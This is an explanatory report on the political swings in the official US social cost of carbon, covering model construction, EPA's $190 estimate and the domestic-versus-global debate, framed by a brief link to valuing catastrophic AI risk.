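# Political swings in the US social cost of carbon, and what they show about official valuations of catastrophic AI risk

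## What the social cost of carbon is and how the official US figure has changed

The social cost of carbon is the present dollar value of the future net damage from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. US agencies have used estimates of it since 2008, mainly to judge whether rules such as fuel economy standards and limits on power plants are worth what they cost. The official figure has changed with the presidency. For a ton emitted in 2020, it was about $50 at the end of the Obama administration, $7 or $1 in the first Trump administration, and $51 and then $190 under President Biden. In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on this harm, with narrow exceptions.

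The US social cost of carbon is an official valuation, meaning a dollar amount for a harm that the executive branch tells its agencies to use when they weigh rules. Because climate damage is global, spread over centuries and possibly catastrophic, the record of this valuation bears on the newer question of whether policy on catastrophic AI risk should also rest on an official figure. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or comparable harm.

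Estimates of the social cost of carbon include lost crops, illness, flood damage and harm to ecosystems. They also subtract gains, such as lower heating bills, which is why the social cost is defined as net damage. Despite the name, estimates are usually given per ton of carbon dioxide. A ton of carbon yields 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so $26 per ton of carbon dioxide equals about $95 per ton of carbon.

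### Why a regulator wants a dollar figure per ton

Agencies do this calculation because of Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The order says that, as far as the law permits, an agency should adopt a rule only on "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) opens with that passage and presents the first common estimate that federal agencies had modeled themselves.

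GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the audit office that serves Congress, describes the procedure. The order covers significant rules, including any likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. For each one, the agency writes a regulatory impact analysis comparing the rule's costs and benefits with those of reasonable alternatives. It sends the analysis and the draft rule to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and then publishes the proposal for public comment. OMB's general instructions for these analyses, Circular A-4, date from 2003.

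The cost of complying with a climate rule arrives in dollars and the benefit arrives in tons. The social cost of carbon converts one into the other:

climate benefit in a year = tons of carbon dioxide cut that year × social cost of carbon for that year

The agency does this for every year the rule is in force, converts each result to its present value and adds them up. GAO gives the example of a 2014 Department of Energy standard for walk-in coolers and freezers. The department multiplied the tons saved in each year by that year's official value, then discounted the results to the present.

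A hypothetical rule costs $300 million and cuts emissions by 10 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2020. At $51 a ton, the climate benefit is $510 million, which exceeds the cost. At $190 a ton it is $1.9 billion, but at $7 it is $70 million, and the rule would need other benefits to justify its cost. Most real rules do have other benefits, such as cleaner air, so the carbon value can, but need not, determine whether total benefits exceed costs.

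The multiplication is valid only if each ton does about the same damage as the next. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon thought this assumption reasonable for rules with a small effect on cumulative global emissions, which include most federal rules. It left open whether the social cost of carbon was the right tool for policies with a large effect on that total.

### How analysts build an estimate

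The estimate comes from an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links emissions, warming and economic damage. From 2010 until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced newer components in 2023, the official figures came from three such models: DICE, by the economist William Nordhaus; PAGE, by Chris Hope; and FUND, which Richard Tol first developed. The calculation has four steps.

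Analysts begin by projecting population, income and emissions. The official US estimates project these to 2300. GAO describes the US baseline as "business as usual", meaning emissions follow their existing trend without further policies to cut them.

The model then converts emissions into a concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and that concentration into a rise in global temperature. To isolate the effect of a single ton, analysts run the model twice, once with baseline emissions and once with a small pulse of extra carbon dioxide, typically one ton, added in the year of interest. The remaining steps use the difference between the two runs.

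The third step is the damage function, the part of the model that turns warming into dollars of loss. In the 2010 version of DICE, warming of 3.4 °C above the 1900 level costs the world 2.8 percent of its output in 2095, or $12 trillion. Modelers disagree considerably about this step. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2013) lists each model's results separately. In one scenario, with the same emissions and the same 2.5 percent discount rate, the average damage per ton was $129 in PAGE, $72 in DICE and $39 in FUND. A few of the FUND runs showed a net benefit from the extra ton.

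In the last step, analysts convert future damage to its value today by reducing it by a set percentage for each year, called the discount rate. A higher rate produces a lower social cost of carbon.

The working group ran each of its three models 10,000 times on each of five scenarios, which gave 150,000 estimates at each discount rate. From these it drew four official values: the averages at 5, 3 and 2.5 percent, and the 95th percentile at 3 percent, which represented damage much worse than expected. It treated the average at 3 percent as the central value, the one most news reports give, but urged agencies to use all four. In the 2021 version, the four values for a ton emitted in 2020 were $14, $51, $76 and $152.

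### The 2008 ruling and the first common figure

Agencies began to value carbon regularly because a court objected when one of them did not. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets fuel economy standards, issued a rule for light trucks. Its analysis put no dollar value on the carbon dioxide emissions the rule would prevent. An environmental group and eleven states were among the petitioners who challenged the rule in *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western United States, held that the omission was arbitrary and capricious and sent the rule back to the agency. The judges acknowledged that published estimates covered a range, but wrote that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero," as quoted in EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of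 Greenhouse Gases* (2023).

The ruling required the agency to use a figure but did not specify one. Before any president had set a government-wide figure, EPA and the Departments of Energy and Transportation each drew their own from the academic literature, and GAO found that these ranged from $0 to $159 for a ton emitted in 2007. The agencies differed on the discount rate and on whether to count damage only inside the United States (a domestic figure) or everywhere (a global figure). In its fuel economy rule for model year 2011, the Department of Transportation used a domestic figure of $2 and a global figure of $33. The Department of Energy finalized a rule in October 2008 with a domestic range of $0 to $20. EPA, in a preliminary notice the same year, gave global averages of $40 at a discount rate of about 3 percent and $68 at about 2 percent.

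In early 2009 OMB and the Council of Economic Advisers convened the interagency working group, partly to end this inconsistency. The group first took averages from published studies and issued five interim values, from $5 to $55 a ton. The central value, $19, was halfway between the averages at discount rates of 5 percent ($5) and 3 percent ($33). The group then ran the three models itself and published the first estimates in the official series in February 2010.

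### The official values

The table gives the central value at each stage for a ton emitted in 2020. The last column converts each value to 2020 dollars so the rows can be compared.

| Period or date | Central value | Emission year | Dollar year | Discount rate | Damage counted | In 2020 dollars, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | $26 | 2020 | 2007 | 3% | Global | $32 |
| 2013 (May, revised November) | $43 | 2020 | 2007 | 3% | Global | $53 |
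| August 2016 | $42 | 2020 | 2007 | 3% | Global | $51 |
| 2017 to 2020 | $7 | 2020 | 2018 | 3% | Domestic | $7 |
| 2017 to 2020 | $1 | 2020 | 2018 | 7% | Domestic | $1 |
| February 2021 | $51 | 2020 | 2020 | 3% | Global | $51 |
| November 2023 (EPA only) | $190 | 2020 | 2020 | 2% at first, then falling | Global | $190 |
| Since May 2025 | None | – | – | – | – | – |

Press accounts often quote these numbers without saying which year's dollars they use, so some apparent changes are only adjustments for inflation. The August 2016 estimate, for example, is $42 in 2007 dollars on EPA's *The Social Cost of Carbon*, a web page from the end of the Obama years. GAO restated it as $50 in 2018 dollars, and the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021) gives it as $51 in 2020 dollars. An article that reports $50 under Obama and $51 under Biden is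 therefore reporting the same estimate twice. Similarly, the 2013 value, $43, became $46 on EPA's *Climate Change* page, which used 2011 dollars.

The emission year causes more trouble, because the official value is higher for tons emitted later. These tons add to the strain on natural and economic systems that are already stressed, and they damage a larger economy. In the 2021 document, the central value is $51 for a ton emitted in 2020, $62 for 2030 and $85 for 2050. From 2010 to 2023, the estimate for the same emission year and in the same dollars grew about sixfold, from $32 to $190. The increase looks ninefold if the $190 is compared with the 2010 document's $21, which is for a ton emitted in 2010.

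### Who changed the figure, and by how much

The central value rose by nearly two thirds in 2013, from $26 to $43, without a presidential order. The modelers had published new versions of DICE, PAGE and FUND, and the working group ran them with its old discount rates, scenarios and assumptions about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The new versions treated damage from rising seas differently, and PAGE now assumed that people would adapt less easily. OMB's *Technical Support Document* (2013) notice, which invited public comment that November, described a revision of the May figures as "minor technical corrections". Further corrections in 2015 lowered the central value to $42.

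In March 2017 President Trump signed Executive Order 13783, which disbanded the working group, withdrew its estimates "as no longer representative of governmental policy" and directed agencies to follow Circular A-4 when they valued greenhouse gases. The order contained no replacement figure, so EPA calculated one with the same three models, counting only domestic damage and using discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. EPA (2019) then used this domestic figure in its analysis of repealing the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's rule on carbon emissions from power plants.

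GAO put the resulting drop at about a factor of seven, from $50 to $7 at a 3 percent discount rate. EPA had kept the same models, and this comparison uses the same rate, so the whole drop comes from leaving out damage abroad. Switching to the 7 percent rate as well brings the figure down to $1, a drop of roughly a factor of fifty, though that ratio is very imprecise because the $1 is rounded to the nearest dollar.

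President Biden reversed the change on his first day in office, January 20, 2021, with Executive Order 13990. He re-established the working group and gave it 30 days to publish interim values that took global damage into account. The group adjusted its 2016 estimates for inflation and promised a full revision by January 2022. That revision was still unfinished in November 2023, when EPA published its own estimates alongside a rule on oil and gas emissions. The $190 was therefore a single agency's figure, while the $51 had been government-wide. EPA used a lower discount rate, newer climate and damage models, and new projections of population and income, which together multiplied the central value by 3.7.

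The $190 figure is about 27 times the $7 figure. This is a wider spread than the working group gave as a guide to its uncertainty in 2021, when its four values ranged from $14 to $152, a factor of about 11. The factor of 27 reflects changes in scope, discount rate and model. It also compares 2018 dollars with 2020 dollars, which shifts it by only two or three percent.

President Trump disbanded the working group a second time in January 2025, through Executive Order 14154, and the White House memorandum followed in May. The memorandum's effect was visible by June, when *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that EPA had proposed to repeal the Biden-era carbon limits on power plants, with an impact analysis that put no dollar value on the resulting climate damage.

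## The case for a global figure at a low discount rate

The May 2025 memorandum set aside an approach that federal analysts had developed, with one interruption, since 2009. The interagency working group began it, and a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine redesigned it in 2017. EPA then produced the $190 version, largely from components built by the research institute Resources for the Future and academic teams. All of these groups reason that if a regulatory impact analysis is to show what society gains from a rule, its carbon value should cover the whole harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, and specialists should revise that value as research improves.

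The figure is global because a ton emitted abroad harms Americans as much as a ton emitted at home, and EPA argues that every country is worse off if each counts only its own losses. The discount rate is low because EPA infers it from the returns on safe government debt, which have fallen over four decades. The Academies committee recommended a way of computing the rate and the dollar value but didn't endorse a particular number for either.

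### The working group's procedure, 2010 to 2016

The working group used three existing models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, as their developers had published them. It ran all three with the same economic scenarios, range of climate sensitivity and discount rates.

The five scenarios came from a modeling exercise at Stanford University. Four assumed business as usual and the fifth assumed substantial action to cut emissions. The group gave all five equal weight. The scenarios stopped at 2100, so the group extended them to 2300. It assumed that population growth would fall in a straight line to zero in 2200, that growth in income per person would do the same by 2300, and that carbon emitted per dollar of output would keep changing at its 2090s rate.

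Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The group used the same probability distribution for it in all three models, fitted to the 2007 findings of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The median was 3 °C, with a 5 percent chance of more than 7.1 °C. The group left everything else, including the carbon cycle, sea level and the damage function, as each model's developer had designed it.

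The official averages used three discount rates. The group chose 3 percent because that was roughly the average return on long-term Treasury notes when OMB wrote Circular A-4. The 5 percent rate allowed for the possibility that climate damage will be largest in futures where the economy does well, which would make preventing it less valuable as insurance. The 2.5 percent rate reflected uncertainty about future interest rates and ethical objections to discounting the losses of later generations at 3 percent or more. The group added the 95th percentile because an average gives no extra weight to people's wish to avoid very bad outcomes.

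In 2014 GAO examined how the group had worked. By EPA's account, GAO concluded that the group decided by consensus, relied on existing academic literature and models, disclosed limitations, and took in new information. This favorable finding concerns procedure and does not establish that the models were right. Because the group relied on existing models, its damage functions improved only when the modelers published new versions. By 2023 EPA judged that the versions in official use lagged behind the research.

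### What the National Academies asked for

In 2015 the working group announced that it would ask the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review its method. In a 2016 interim report, the Academies advised against a quick update within the existing framework. They proposed a new framework in their final report, *Valuing Climate Damages*, in January 2017.

The committee wanted the calculation split into four separate modules: population, income and emissions; climate; damage; and discounting. For each of DICE, PAGE and FUND, one small team had to represent all of these subjects. With separate modules, demographers could revise and check the population projections, and climate scientists could do the same for the temperature response, without rebuilding the rest.

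The committee also specified what each module should do in the near term. The projections should combine statistical methods with expert judgment and assign probabilities to the results. A simple climate model should reproduce the behavior of much larger ones. The damage module should draw on recent studies, and the discount rate should depend on economic growth. For all four modules, the committee asked for peer-reviewed science, an explicit account of uncertainty, documentation clear enough for outsiders to assess, and computer code that researchers could access. It suggested an update about every five years.

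A fixed update cycle matters to the case for an official figure because it would tie changes in the number to new research rather than elections. Two months after the committee reported, President Trump disbanded the group that was supposed to carry out its advice, and the first cycle never began. The first full set of federal estimates to follow the committee's near-term advice appeared almost seven years after the committee's report.

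### The interim figure and EPA's early release

President Biden's Executive Order 13990 told agencies to count the full benefits of cutting greenhouse gas emissions "as accurately as possible" (quoted in the summary report of EPA's peer review, EPA 2023). It asked the revived working group to produce new estimates, recommend which kinds of government decisions should use them, and set up a standard process for reviewing and updating them.

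The order allowed 30 days, far too little time to build four new modules, so the group reissued its 2016 estimates as interim values. It defended the $51 figure on procedural grounds, saying that agencies needed values at once and that these were the latest it had produced through a transparent process, with peer-reviewed methods and the science available at the time. The group acknowledged that the values were dated and encouraged agencies to consider testing lower discount rates. In May 2021 it invited public comment on how to include newer research.

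EPA was a member of the group but published its own estimates first. It used draft estimates in a side calculation for its December 2022 proposal on oil and gas emissions. According to its web page on the estimates (EPA 2023), it then revised them after public comment and peer review and used them in the final rule a year later. EPA's report does not explain why the agency did not wait for the group, beyond remarking that it presents its estimates "while that process continues." The circumstances suggest a practical reason, though EPA does not give it as its motive. The agency had a major rule to finish, the new components were in print by 2022, and the group was well past its January 2022 deadline.

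### How EPA reached $190

The projections come from Resources for the Future. For population, statisticians extended the United Nations' forecasting method to 2300, and ten demographers reviewed the result. The demographers thought the range for world fertility was too narrow, so the statisticians reduced its lower end from 1.66 to 1.20 children per woman. On average, the projections show world population peaking at about 11 billion and falling below 10 billion by 2300.

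To project income, researchers began with a statistical model based on 118 years of data from 113 countries. The project also tested ten economists on questions with known answers, then collected their ranges for long-run growth and gave more weight to those who had judged their own uncertainty well. The economists' combined view does not affect the projections before 2030 and has full influence from 2200. A separate panel of ten experts on energy and climate policy gave ranges for emissions up to 2300, taking into account the policies they expected governments to adopt. In the average projection, carbon dioxide emissions peak at 42 billion tons a year before 2030.

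Doing well on test questions is weak evidence of foresight about the year 2300. The method's main advantage over the Stanford scenarios is that it assigns probabilities to different futures. The most distant years also matter less than the time span suggests, because the discounted yearly damage from a ton emitted in 2022 peaks around 2070 in the Resources for the Future model and then declines.

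EPA fed the emissions into FaIR, a simplified climate model that approximates the global temperatures of much larger models and runs fast enough to repeat thousands of times. The version EPA used matches the IPCC's 2021 assessment, which had narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity. As a result, the average sensitivity fell from 3.5 °C in the working group's runs to 3.2 °C, and the 95th percentile fell from 7.1 °C to 5.0 °C.

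To turn warming into dollars, EPA used three damage estimates:

- DSCIM, from a research consortium called the Climate Impact Lab, divides the world into nearly 25,000 regions. Its authors measured how past swings in temperature affected deaths, energy use, working hours and crops, and how the effects varied with income and climate. They then projected those relationships forward and added a separate model of coastal damage.
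- GIVE, from Resources for the Future and the University of California, Berkeley, covers 184 countries. It draws on published studies of deaths, farming, energy for heating and cooling, and rising seas.
- Howard and Sterner (2017) pooled 20 earlier estimates of damage to the world economy as a whole. EPA chose the version of their results that gives the lowest cost per ton.

Deaths account for much of the total, so the estimate depends on the dollar value assigned to each one. EPA used its standard value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that add up to one death avoided. For Americans, this was about $10 million in 2020. For other countries, EPA scaled the value in proportion to income per person.

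The discounting module uses a formula that the economist Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928:

discount rate = ρ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, ρ (rho) is the rate at which people prefer well-being now to well-being later, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. In its central case, EPA set ρ at 0.2 percent and η at 1.24, which gives a discount rate averaging 2 percent over the first decade. The formula gives about 2.1 percent if g is 1.5 percent a year, but only about 0.8 percent if g is 0.5 percent. The method therefore gives more weight to damage in a poorer future, which builds in some of the risk aversion that the working group had tried to represent with its 95th percentile.

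EPA ran the linked modules 10,000 times for each damage estimate at each of three starting rates, then averaged the three damage estimates with equal weight. The table shows the results in 2020 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide. EPA rounds to two significant figures, so the averages do not always equal the mean of the rows above them.

| Damage estimate | 2020 ton, 2.5% | 2020 ton, 2% | 2020 ton, 1.5% | 2030 ton, 2.5% | 2030 ton, 2% | 2030 ton, 1.5% |
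|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSCIM | $110 | $190 | $330 | $140 | $230 | $390 |
| GIVE | $120 | $190 | $310 | $150 | $220 | $350 |
| Howard and Sterner | $120 | $200 | $370 | $150 | $240 | $420 |
| EPA's average | $120 | $190 | $340 | $140 | $230 | $380 |

The three totals are very close, and EPA presents the estimates as separate lines of evidence, but their components differ much more. For a ton emitted in 2030, at the 2 percent rate, health accounts for $179 of DSCIM's $233 and agriculture for only $4. In GIVE, health accounts for $104 of the $219 and agriculture for $103. DSCIM also includes $47 for lost labor, which GIVE does not cover. Adding the larger figure from each category would give about $340, and adding the smaller, with nothing for labor, would give about $105. The totals are therefore close partly by luck, and their closeness makes the damage step look more settled than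 it is.

### Peer review and outside checks

Seven outside reviewers finished examining the draft in May 2023. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper calls it "a huge advance" that incorporates all of the Academies' short-term recommendations and some of the longer-term ones. EPA's final report quotes a supportive passage from each reviewer, though some are more guarded. One reviewer found the approach well designed but said the document lacked key details, and another judged the conclusions sound "within the self-constrained scope of its analysis." The reviewers' main request for future work was to include more kinds of damage. EPA added discussion of the omitted damages and considers its estimates likely to be too low because of them.

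Resources for the Future was more emphatic. In its public comment on the draft, *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the institute called EPA's numbers the best available and urged that they replace the interim values. The institute had a stake in those numbers, since EPA had used its projections, its damage model and its method of setting the discount rate. The $185 that its researchers published in *Nature* in 2022 is also weak confirmation of EPA's $190, because the two figures share most of their components.

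A survey by the economist Robert Pindyck, which EPA cites, offers a more independent comparison. Answers from several hundred experts in climate science and economics implied an average of roughly $200 a ton. The economists averaged $174 and the other experts close to $300. Respondents who reported high confidence in their answers averaged between $108 and $138. The $190 figure is within the range of expert opinion in the survey, but that range is wide.

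Peer reviewers can check whether EPA competently carried out its choices about global scope and discounting, but their expertise does not settle whose losses should count or how much weight later generations deserve. In *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2023) criticize the draft on several grounds but accept the modular model and the three damage estimates as scientific advances. They classify the global scope and the approach to discounting as normative judgments. EPA takes its discount rate from market evidence but acknowledges that choosing one rate over another has ethical consequences.

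### Why damage per ton rose while projected emissions fell

One objection is that the new figure is incoherent. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* points out that EPA's projections contain about 5,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2300, compared with an average of 17,195 billion in the working group's scenarios. Yet for a ton emitted in 2050, EPA's value is $310 and the working group's was $85. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, had already argued in comments on the proposed oil and gas rule that implausibly high emissions in the old scenarios inflated the official values (CEI 2023). If that is right, switching to lower emissions should have reduced the figure.

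The objection is partly right, because damage functions usually steepen as the world warms. If damage rises with the square of warming, an extra hundredth of a degree does twice as much damage in a world that is 4 °C warmer as in one that is 2 °C warmer. Lower emissions keep the world cooler, which by itself makes the next ton less harmful.

For each future year, the model multiplies the extra warming from the next ton of emissions by the cost of that warming and by a discount factor, then adds up the results. Background emissions affect the cost of extra warming, but so do the damage function and the size of the economy. EPA changed nearly all of these inputs at once. National Review is wrong to assert that the damage from the next ton "depends entirely on the cumulative quantity of tons projected in the baseline," because that quantity is only one of the inputs.

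Lowering the discount rate had the largest effect of any change that EPA isolates. New York State's environmental agency reran the working group's estimate with the old models and the old, high emissions projections, changing only the constant discount rate, from 3 to 2 percent. EPA reports that this raised the value for a ton emitted in 2020 from $51 to $121. Half of the dollar increase from $51 to $190 therefore did not come from the new emissions projections. The remaining rise, from $121 to $190, is about 60 percent, and it occurred even though projected emissions were lower.

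Two of EPA's other changes, a new climate model (FaIR) and new damage functions, raised the figure. Researchers had found that warming in DICE, FUND and PAGE came too slowly after a pulse of carbon dioxide, compared with FaIR calibrated to match 256 climate models. Warming arrives sooner in FaIR, so discounting shrinks the damage less. The newer damage functions also give higher costs for the same warming. In one comparison, replacing the damage function from a 2016 version of DICE with GIVE's raised the value from $59 to $80, with the new projections, the new climate model and a 3 percent starting discount rate held fixed.

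The gap in emissions also matters less than its size suggests, because two of the three centuries in the totals come after 2100, and tons emitted then cannot warm earlier years. The effect of the lower baseline is still not negligible, since damage after 2100 contributes significantly to EPA's figure, and contributes more at a low discount rate.

Cost of Carbon Project's *Responses to Misguided Concerns*, an advocate's defense of EPA's new estimates, notes that they are not uniformly higher than the old ones. EPA's central value for a ton of methane emitted in 2020 rose only slightly, from $1,500 to $1,600. The old method would have given $2,700 at a constant 2 percent discount rate, so the remaining changes together lowered the value for methane. That would not have happened if EPA had simply chosen every input to raise the estimates.

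National Review also objects that GIVE's farm losses come from a study that used RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions. GIVE uses the study to estimate losses at 1, 2 and 3 °C of warming, and then applies those losses to the temperatures in its own runs. It does not use the scenario's emissions, which would be a serious inconsistency.

A higher cost per ton is therefore consistent with lower total emissions. The magazine has a stronger complaint about EPA's explanation. It is wrong to say that EPA gives no account of the increase, since the report includes the steps from $51 to $121 to $190. But EPA says the new parts interact too closely for a complete breakdown, and its account does not separate out the effect of the lower emissions. That effect probably held the new figure down, but EPA does not show by how much.

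## The case for a domestic figure, and whose damage should count

EPA's $190 figure includes damage everywhere, while the $7 it used under the first Trump administration includes only damage inside the United States. Economists who defend a domestic figure argue that when a government makes its own citizens pay for a rule, it should tell them what they get for the money. This argument does not require disputing any climate science.

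The switch to a domestic figure began with section 5 of the White House's *Executive Order 13783* (2017), which President Trump signed on March 28. He disbanded the working group and withdrew six of its documents, from the first estimates of February 2010 to the update of August 2016. He required any dollar estimate to follow Circular A-4 of 2003, as far as the law allowed, on both discount rates and "domestic versus international impacts", but he did not order agencies to ignore damage abroad.

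*President Trump's Energy Independence Policy*, a White House fact sheet on the order, said that the previous administration had not used the best available science and economics. EPA's response did little to support that complaint. GAO found in 2020 that the agency had kept the working group's three models and changed only the geographic scope and the discount rates.

To isolate American damage, EPA took the US values from two of the models. The third model calculates only a worldwide total, so EPA assumed that 10 percent of it fell on the United States. GAO compared the resulting values with the working group's at the same 3 percent rate, in 2018 dollars per ton:

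| Year of emission | Global figure (2016) | Domestic figure (2017 to 2020) | Domestic as share of global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 | $7 | 14% |
| 2030 | $60 | $8 | 13% |
| 2040 | $72 | $9 | 13% |
| 2050 | $82 | $11 | 13% |

EPA still reported the global figure in sensitivity analyses, which test how far a result depends on an assumption. Its estimate was $55 to $66 a ton for emissions between 2025 and 2035, the same as the working group's. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left the global figure out of its 2018 fuel economy proposal, then included it in a sensitivity analysis for the final rule in April 2020.

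EPA described its domestic values as interim, for use until someone acted on the National Academies' advice. OMB staff told GAO that no federal agency was responsible for acting on that advice. GAO recommended that OMB name one, and OMB did not comment on the recommendation.

### Why an agency might count only American damage

In Circular A-4, OMB asks agencies to focus on how a rule helps or burdens "citizens and residents of the United States" and to report any likely effects abroad separately. The working group acknowledged that its global figure departed from this default and defended the departure by arguing that climate change is a global problem. OMB staff told GAO, however, that the circular gives agencies broad latitude to present effects abroad in addition to the main domestic results.

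*Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits* (Gayer and Viscusi, 2016) gives the fullest scholarly defense of the default. Economists call the question of whose gains and losses to count "standing." According to the paper, analysts normally add up benefits across the political jurisdiction whose citizens bear the cost. A state weighing a project, for example, counts only its own residents' gains.

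Gayer and Viscusi take their reasoning from the economics of public goods. Suppose a state could clean up a river for $10 million, and the cleanup is worth $6 million to its own residents and $8 million to people downstream in other states. The project is worth doing for the country, but the state would lose by it. If the federal government pays half through a matching grant, the state's cost falls to $5 million and it goes ahead. Without the grant, the state has no incentive to count the people downstream, and standard practice would leave them out, since they pay nothing. Gayer and Viscusi compare the United States to the state without a grant, because its emission cuts help the whole world and no other country helps pay for them.

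Whether a climate policy looks worthwhile can depend on whether its benefits are counted globally or only in the United States. Resources for the Future's *Global Benefit-Cost Analysis in US Climate Policy* gives an illustration in which Americans spend $9 billion and the world avoids $31 billion in climate damage. The Mercatus Center's *Why Conservatives and Libertarians Should Think Globally About Environmental Policy* cites an estimate that 7 to 23 percent of the global social cost of carbon falls on the United States. At those shares, the United States would receive between $2 billion and $7 billion of the $31 billion benefit. That is less than the $9 billion cost, so the policy, which easily passes a global test, would fail a domestic one unless cleaner air or some other benefit at home made up the difference.

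Gayer and Viscusi also find a domestic focus in the legal texts. President Clinton's order on regulatory analysis opens with what "the American people deserve", and Congress wrote the Clean Air Act to protect "the Nation's air resources". One section of the act covers pollution that harms another country, but it applies only if that country gives the United States essentially the same rights. They claim that nothing in the law supports giving foreign benefits the same weight as American ones. They do not suggest that the act forbids a global figure, and courts have accepted one.

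Supporters of a domestic figure also cite precedents. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, economists surveyed only Americans about what the loss meant to them. When EPA restricted asbestos the same year, it left the costs to Canada out of its analysis. EPA explains the tradition differently, saying that agencies look mainly at domestic effects because most rules mainly affect people inside the country. It adds that agencies routinely count the full cost of complying with a rule, including the part that falls on foreign owners, employees and customers. If that is right, a strictly domestic carbon value compares American benefits with costs that are partly foreign.

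Few of the scholars on this side want to suppress the global number. In their letter to the National Academies, *Should Federal Regulatory Agencies Report Benefits to Americans*, Fraas, Lutter and colleagues (2016) asked for an analysis that compares domestic benefits with domestic costs and reports global benefits separately. A 2023 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further. It recommends using both figures side by side and agrees with EPA that the domestic one should not stand alone. EPA's practice from 2017 to 2020 came fairly close to what the letter had requested, but the 2018 fuel economy proposal included no global figure.

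### How much of the damage reaches Americans

Part of this dispute is about facts. A domestic figure is supposed to measure the harm to Americans, but the existing models measure only the harm that physically happens in the United States.

EPA's 2023 report contains several estimates of that smaller quantity, though the agency does not offer them for use in rules. Two come from DSCIM and GIVE, which EPA also used to produce the $190 estimate. Another comes from FrEDI, a model EPA built to study climate damage within the 48 contiguous states. EPA also cites a 2018 study by Ricke and colleagues, who based their estimate on the historical relationship between temperature and national output.

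| Estimate | US damage per ton | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DSCIM | $14 | Deaths from heat and cold, farming, energy, labor, rising seas |
| GIVE | $16 | The same, without labor |
| FrEDI | $37 | More than 20 effects, including wildfire smoke, dirtier air and flooded roads |
| Ricke and colleagues | $48 | Lost output only, so no value for deaths as such |

The top three rows are for a ton emitted in 2030, in 2020 dollars, at the 2 percent starting discount rate. The $48 figure uses a different discounting method and a single scenario, and it ranges from $9 to $332 depending on the assumptions Ricke and colleagues use.

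EPA's global figure for the same 2030 ton is $230. The American share of the global total is about 6 percent in DSCIM and about 7 percent in GIVE. FrEDI's $37 does not imply a share of 16 percent, because it includes kinds of damage that the $230 leaves out. FrEDI uses the same projections and climate model as GIVE, but the additional effects it counts more than double the American figure.

All of these numbers omit harm that starts abroad but reaches Americans. EPA notes that about 9 million US citizens lived abroad in 2020, American direct investment overseas stood at $6.15 trillion, and the military had more than 500 sites in 45 foreign countries. It also cites the 2011 floods in Thailand, which cut hard drive shipments by the American firm Western Digital by 51 percent and interrupted car production in the United States. It adds that drought and displacement may feed conflicts that draw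 in American aid or troops. The economist Maximilian Auffhammer called the domestic figure that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration used a crude approximation that gave no weight to the welfare of Americans serving or living overseas.

Most of the numbers in EPA's list, however, measure exposure rather than loss. The $6.15 trillion is the amount invested, not the amount at stake from one more ton. EPA cites one estimate of an actual spillover, Schenker (2013), which calculated that damage passed on through trade from developing to developed countries could make up 16.4 percent of the total cost of climate change to the United States in 2100. If the remainder is damage at home, trade adds about a fifth to it, which would raise GIVE's $16 to $19. To get from $16 to $230, the omitted harm would have to be more than thirteen times as large as the harm GIVE counts. Migration and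 war could be very costly, but EPA gives no dollar estimate for either. The omissions are good evidence that $14 and $16 are too low, but not that the global figure approximates what Americans lose.

It is disputed whether anyone can produce a better domestic estimate. The National Academies concluded that a figure for the United States was "feasible in principle" but that existing methods did not model the necessary interactions among regions. EPA officials told GAO that the models behind the $7 lacked second-order effects that an accurate domestic estimate would need. Critics writing for the Cato Institute reply that there are plenty of economic and environmental data for a relatively complete American estimate, and that EPA discourages researchers from improving one by declining to publish it. They have a point about consistency, since EPA concedes that its global figure is also partial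 and probably too low but publishes it with a warning, and could do the same with a domestic figure.

### Whether other countries respond

Americans also gain when other countries cut their emissions. In a *Science* reply to advocates of a domestic figure, Guivarch, Méjean and colleagues (2016) call climate change a special case because a ton of emissions has the same effect on the atmosphere wherever it comes from. The United States emits about 12 percent of the world's greenhouse gases. If every government counted only the harm to its own people, about 88 percent of the emissions that harm Americans would come from countries that gave that harm no weight.

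This is an argument for wanting other countries to use a global figure. It becomes an argument for the United States to use one only if American conduct influences theirs. A simple formula shows how much depends on this:

value to Americans of cutting one ton = d × (1 + r)

Here d is the damage one ton does to Americans, and r is the number of tons other countries cut in response to each ton the United States cuts, assuming they do so at about the same time. If r is zero, a purely self-interested United States would value a ton at the domestic figure alone. For it to value a ton at $230, r would have to be about 13 using GIVE's $16 for d, or about 5 using FrEDI's $37.

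EPA cites several attempts to measure the response:

- Linsenmeier and colleagues (2023) studied carbon pricing from 1988 to 2021 and found that when one country adopts it, others become more likely to. They conclude that the resulting cuts abroad may exceed the cuts at home.
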